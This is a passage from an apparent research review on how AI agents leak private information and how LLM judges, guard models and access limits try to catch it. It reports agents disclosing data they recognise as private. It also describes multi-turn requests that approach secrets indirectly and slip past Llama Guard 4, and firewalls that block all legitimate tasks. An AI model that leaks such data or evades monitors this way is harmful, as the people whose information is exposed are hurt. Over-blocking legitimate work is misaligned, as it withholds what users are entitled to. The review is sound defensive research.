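The strongest models recognised almost every leak when asked, but leaked information in a quarter to two-fifths of the same scenarios. Instructing them to protect privacy barely changed that rate. A model may apply a norm when asked about it but overlook it during another task, which is a reason to have a separate judge check an agent's messages before it sends them. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

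The recognition scores probably exaggerate how well such a judge would work. The correct answer to every question was "no", so a model that objected to all sharing would score 100%. The privacy prompt raised Llama-3-8B's score by 40 points, but the model may have judged better or just objected more often. The basic question also specified the information and the recipient, whereas a guard would have to find the sensitive detail in a long trajectory by itself. That seems hard for small models. Llama-3-8B recognised 88.8% of the leaks from the bare statements and 31.4% from the trajectories.

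In a small extension, Shao and colleagues added new circumstances to ten scenarios. In one version, the recipient gives a legitimate reason for needing the data. They still counted any sharing as a leak, although under contextual integrity a good reason may make sharing appropriate. To measure false alarms, the benchmark would need versions in which the new circumstance makes sharing acceptable.

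### Adding the features and the law

PrivaCI-Bench includes proper disclosures as well as violations. An LLM reads a case and decides whether a particular law permits it, prohibits it or doesn't apply. The laws include HIPAA, which governs health information in the US, and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Li and colleagues tested general LLMs as judges, first with the case alone and then with retrieved passages of law as well.

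| Judge | HIPAA, case alone | HIPAA, with retrieved law | GDPR, case alone | GDPR, with retrieved law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.8% | 65.0% | 72.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 71.5% | 89.0% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 88.3% | 85.3% | 76.6% |

Retrieved law made all three judges more accurate on HIPAA cases and less accurate on GDPR cases. The researchers attribute such losses to irrelevant passages. Giving the judges the correct values of the five features improved accuracy, particularly on HIPAA cases and a set of US civil-liberties cases. Adding the applicable law improved it further.

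So a written rule helps a judge when it is the right rule. But the researchers supplied the features and the applicable law from their own annotations, which an operator wouldn't have for a new message. When LLMs had to identify the features themselves in multiple-choice questions, their accuracy averaged about 90% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones.

These accuracies are weak evidence of how well the judges detect leaks, because the cases are unbalanced. Only 19 of the 214 HIPAA cases are violations. A judge that missed all 19 and got everything else right would score 91%, higher than any judge in the study. Most of the GDPR cases are violations, so a judge that called everything a violation would score about 78%.

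The GDPR cases also differ in source, since the violations are court cases while the permitted examples are company privacy policies and synthetic stories. A model judging them could score well by recognising the type of document, much as Fomin's probe learned features that identified a dataset.

### When the facts are missing

Most judges have to give a verdict even when the case omits a fact that would decide it. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who accepts ChatGPT's terms of use. Most LLM judges would consider this valid consent, but if the person is a child under 13 in the EU, a guardian has to consent instead.

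Their method has an LLM consider each provision of the law separately and answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". Fixed rules then combine the answers. If two provisions conflict, a special condition, such as the one on children, overrides a general provision. The output includes a verdict and a list of the provisions that depend on missing facts. An operator could use the list to ask for Anna's consent form instead of guessing whether one exists.

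The team reports that nearly every case in the benchmarks it tested has missing or ambiguous context. That is plausible, but the method makes a high figure likely. If an LLM had an independent 5% chance of being unsure about each of 60 provisions, about 95% of cases would have at least one gap. Many of those gaps might not affect the verdict, so a more useful figure would be the share of cases in which a realistic extra fact reverses it.

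### Tests of guard models

The judges in these benchmarks are general LLMs, and researchers have hardly tested guard models on disclosures to the wrong recipient. One of the few relevant studies, *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026), tested Llama Guard 4 on requests to an agent that holds a person's insurance and medical details. The guard received a written privacy rule specifying which details each kind of recipient may have. For example, an insurance agent may learn the details of a policy, but not something meant only for the patient's doctor.

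The study used single requests and conversations of 20 turns. Half of the single requests sought forbidden details, and the others were harmless.

| Filter | Single requests: attacks missed | Single requests: harmless ones flagged | Conversations: attacks missed | Conversations: harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 75.7% | 65% | 100% |
| NeuroFilter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |

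On single requests, Llama Guard 4 caught every attack but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless requests, so it was right only about 62% of the time. Das and Fioretto conclude that a guard trained on general ideas of harm doesn't take enough account of context. The guard may also have reacted to the style of the requests instead of the details requested, because they used a jailbreak-writing tool for the attacks and gave the harmless requests a similar style.

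For conversations, Llama Guard 4 flagged all the harmless ones but only 35% of the attacks, which is worse than random flagging. This may be because legitimate users ask for policy details openly, while attackers approach a secret indirectly over several turns. The comparison doesn't include Llama Guard 4 without the privacy rule, so the rule's effect is unknown.

NeuroFilter is a linear probe on the agent's activations. In conversations, it measures how the activations change from turn to turn. Das and Fioretto found that the activation direction for a privacy violation depends on the setting, so one probe may not work in every setting. NeuroFilter's perfect score on single requests may overstate its accuracy. The data combine 80 prompts with 200 personal profiles, and the researchers only prevented identical combinations from appearing in both training and testing, so a test prompt could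 have appeared in training with a different profile.

More importantly, both filters classify incoming requests, regardless of whether the agent would refuse them or what it would reveal in response. John's request for help with an email should pass such a filter, because the leak happens afterwards. Das and Fioretto mention specialised privacy reward models among earlier defences but don't include one in their comparison.

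Llama Guard 4 also did badly on a related harm, in which an AI model uses a photograph to work out where someone is. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) reports that the guard labelled every image and prompt as safe, at all levels of risk. On the insurance requests it had flagged too much, so a single threshold would be unlikely to fix both problems.

A direct test would keep an outgoing message the same and change the recipient or the terms, as in the example of Anna Reed. Researchers could give a guard the message alone, then add the five features, and finally add a written rule. The guard would get a pair right only if it blocked the leak and allowed the proper disclosure, much as PolicyShiftBench scores images. The same pairs could test a reward model, which should score the message higher when the disclosure is proper.

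### Whether general safety training helps

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) concludes that standard safety training doesn't address privacy, which makes the lack of privacy examples matter more. The paper scored 121 LLMs on nine qualities, including privacy, resistance to jailbreaks and the security of the code they write. Privacy was only weakly related to most of the others, with an average absolute correlation of 0.13.

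That somewhat overstates the result, because the correlation with safety alignment, the quality closest to ordinary harm, was 0.38, which is still modest and corresponds to about 14% of the variation in privacy scores. The privacy score also combines different abilities. Two of its four tests check whether a model repeats personal data from its training text, one covers requests for details such as home addresses, and one compares model and human judgements about sharing information. The study tested LLMs rather than guards, so it gives only a rough indication that a guard good at detecting conventional harms may be poor at detecting leaks.

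### Limiting what the assistant can see

A system can also prevent some leaks by keeping information from the assistant. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which applies contextual integrity to document retrieval, assumes that limiting what reaches a model is more reliable than controlling what the model does afterwards. An assistant writing to Anna's employer can't reveal her diagnosis if the system never gives it her medical record.

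Such limits can also block legitimate work. Das and Fioretto tested a set of LLM-based firewalls that let through only 2.5% of attacks in conversations. But the firewalls removed details the agent needed, and its completion rate on legitimate tasks fell from 100% to zero. Someone also has to decide in advance which recipients may have which information, and on what terms. If the rules omit Anna's consent, the system will withhold the information she asked the clinic to send.
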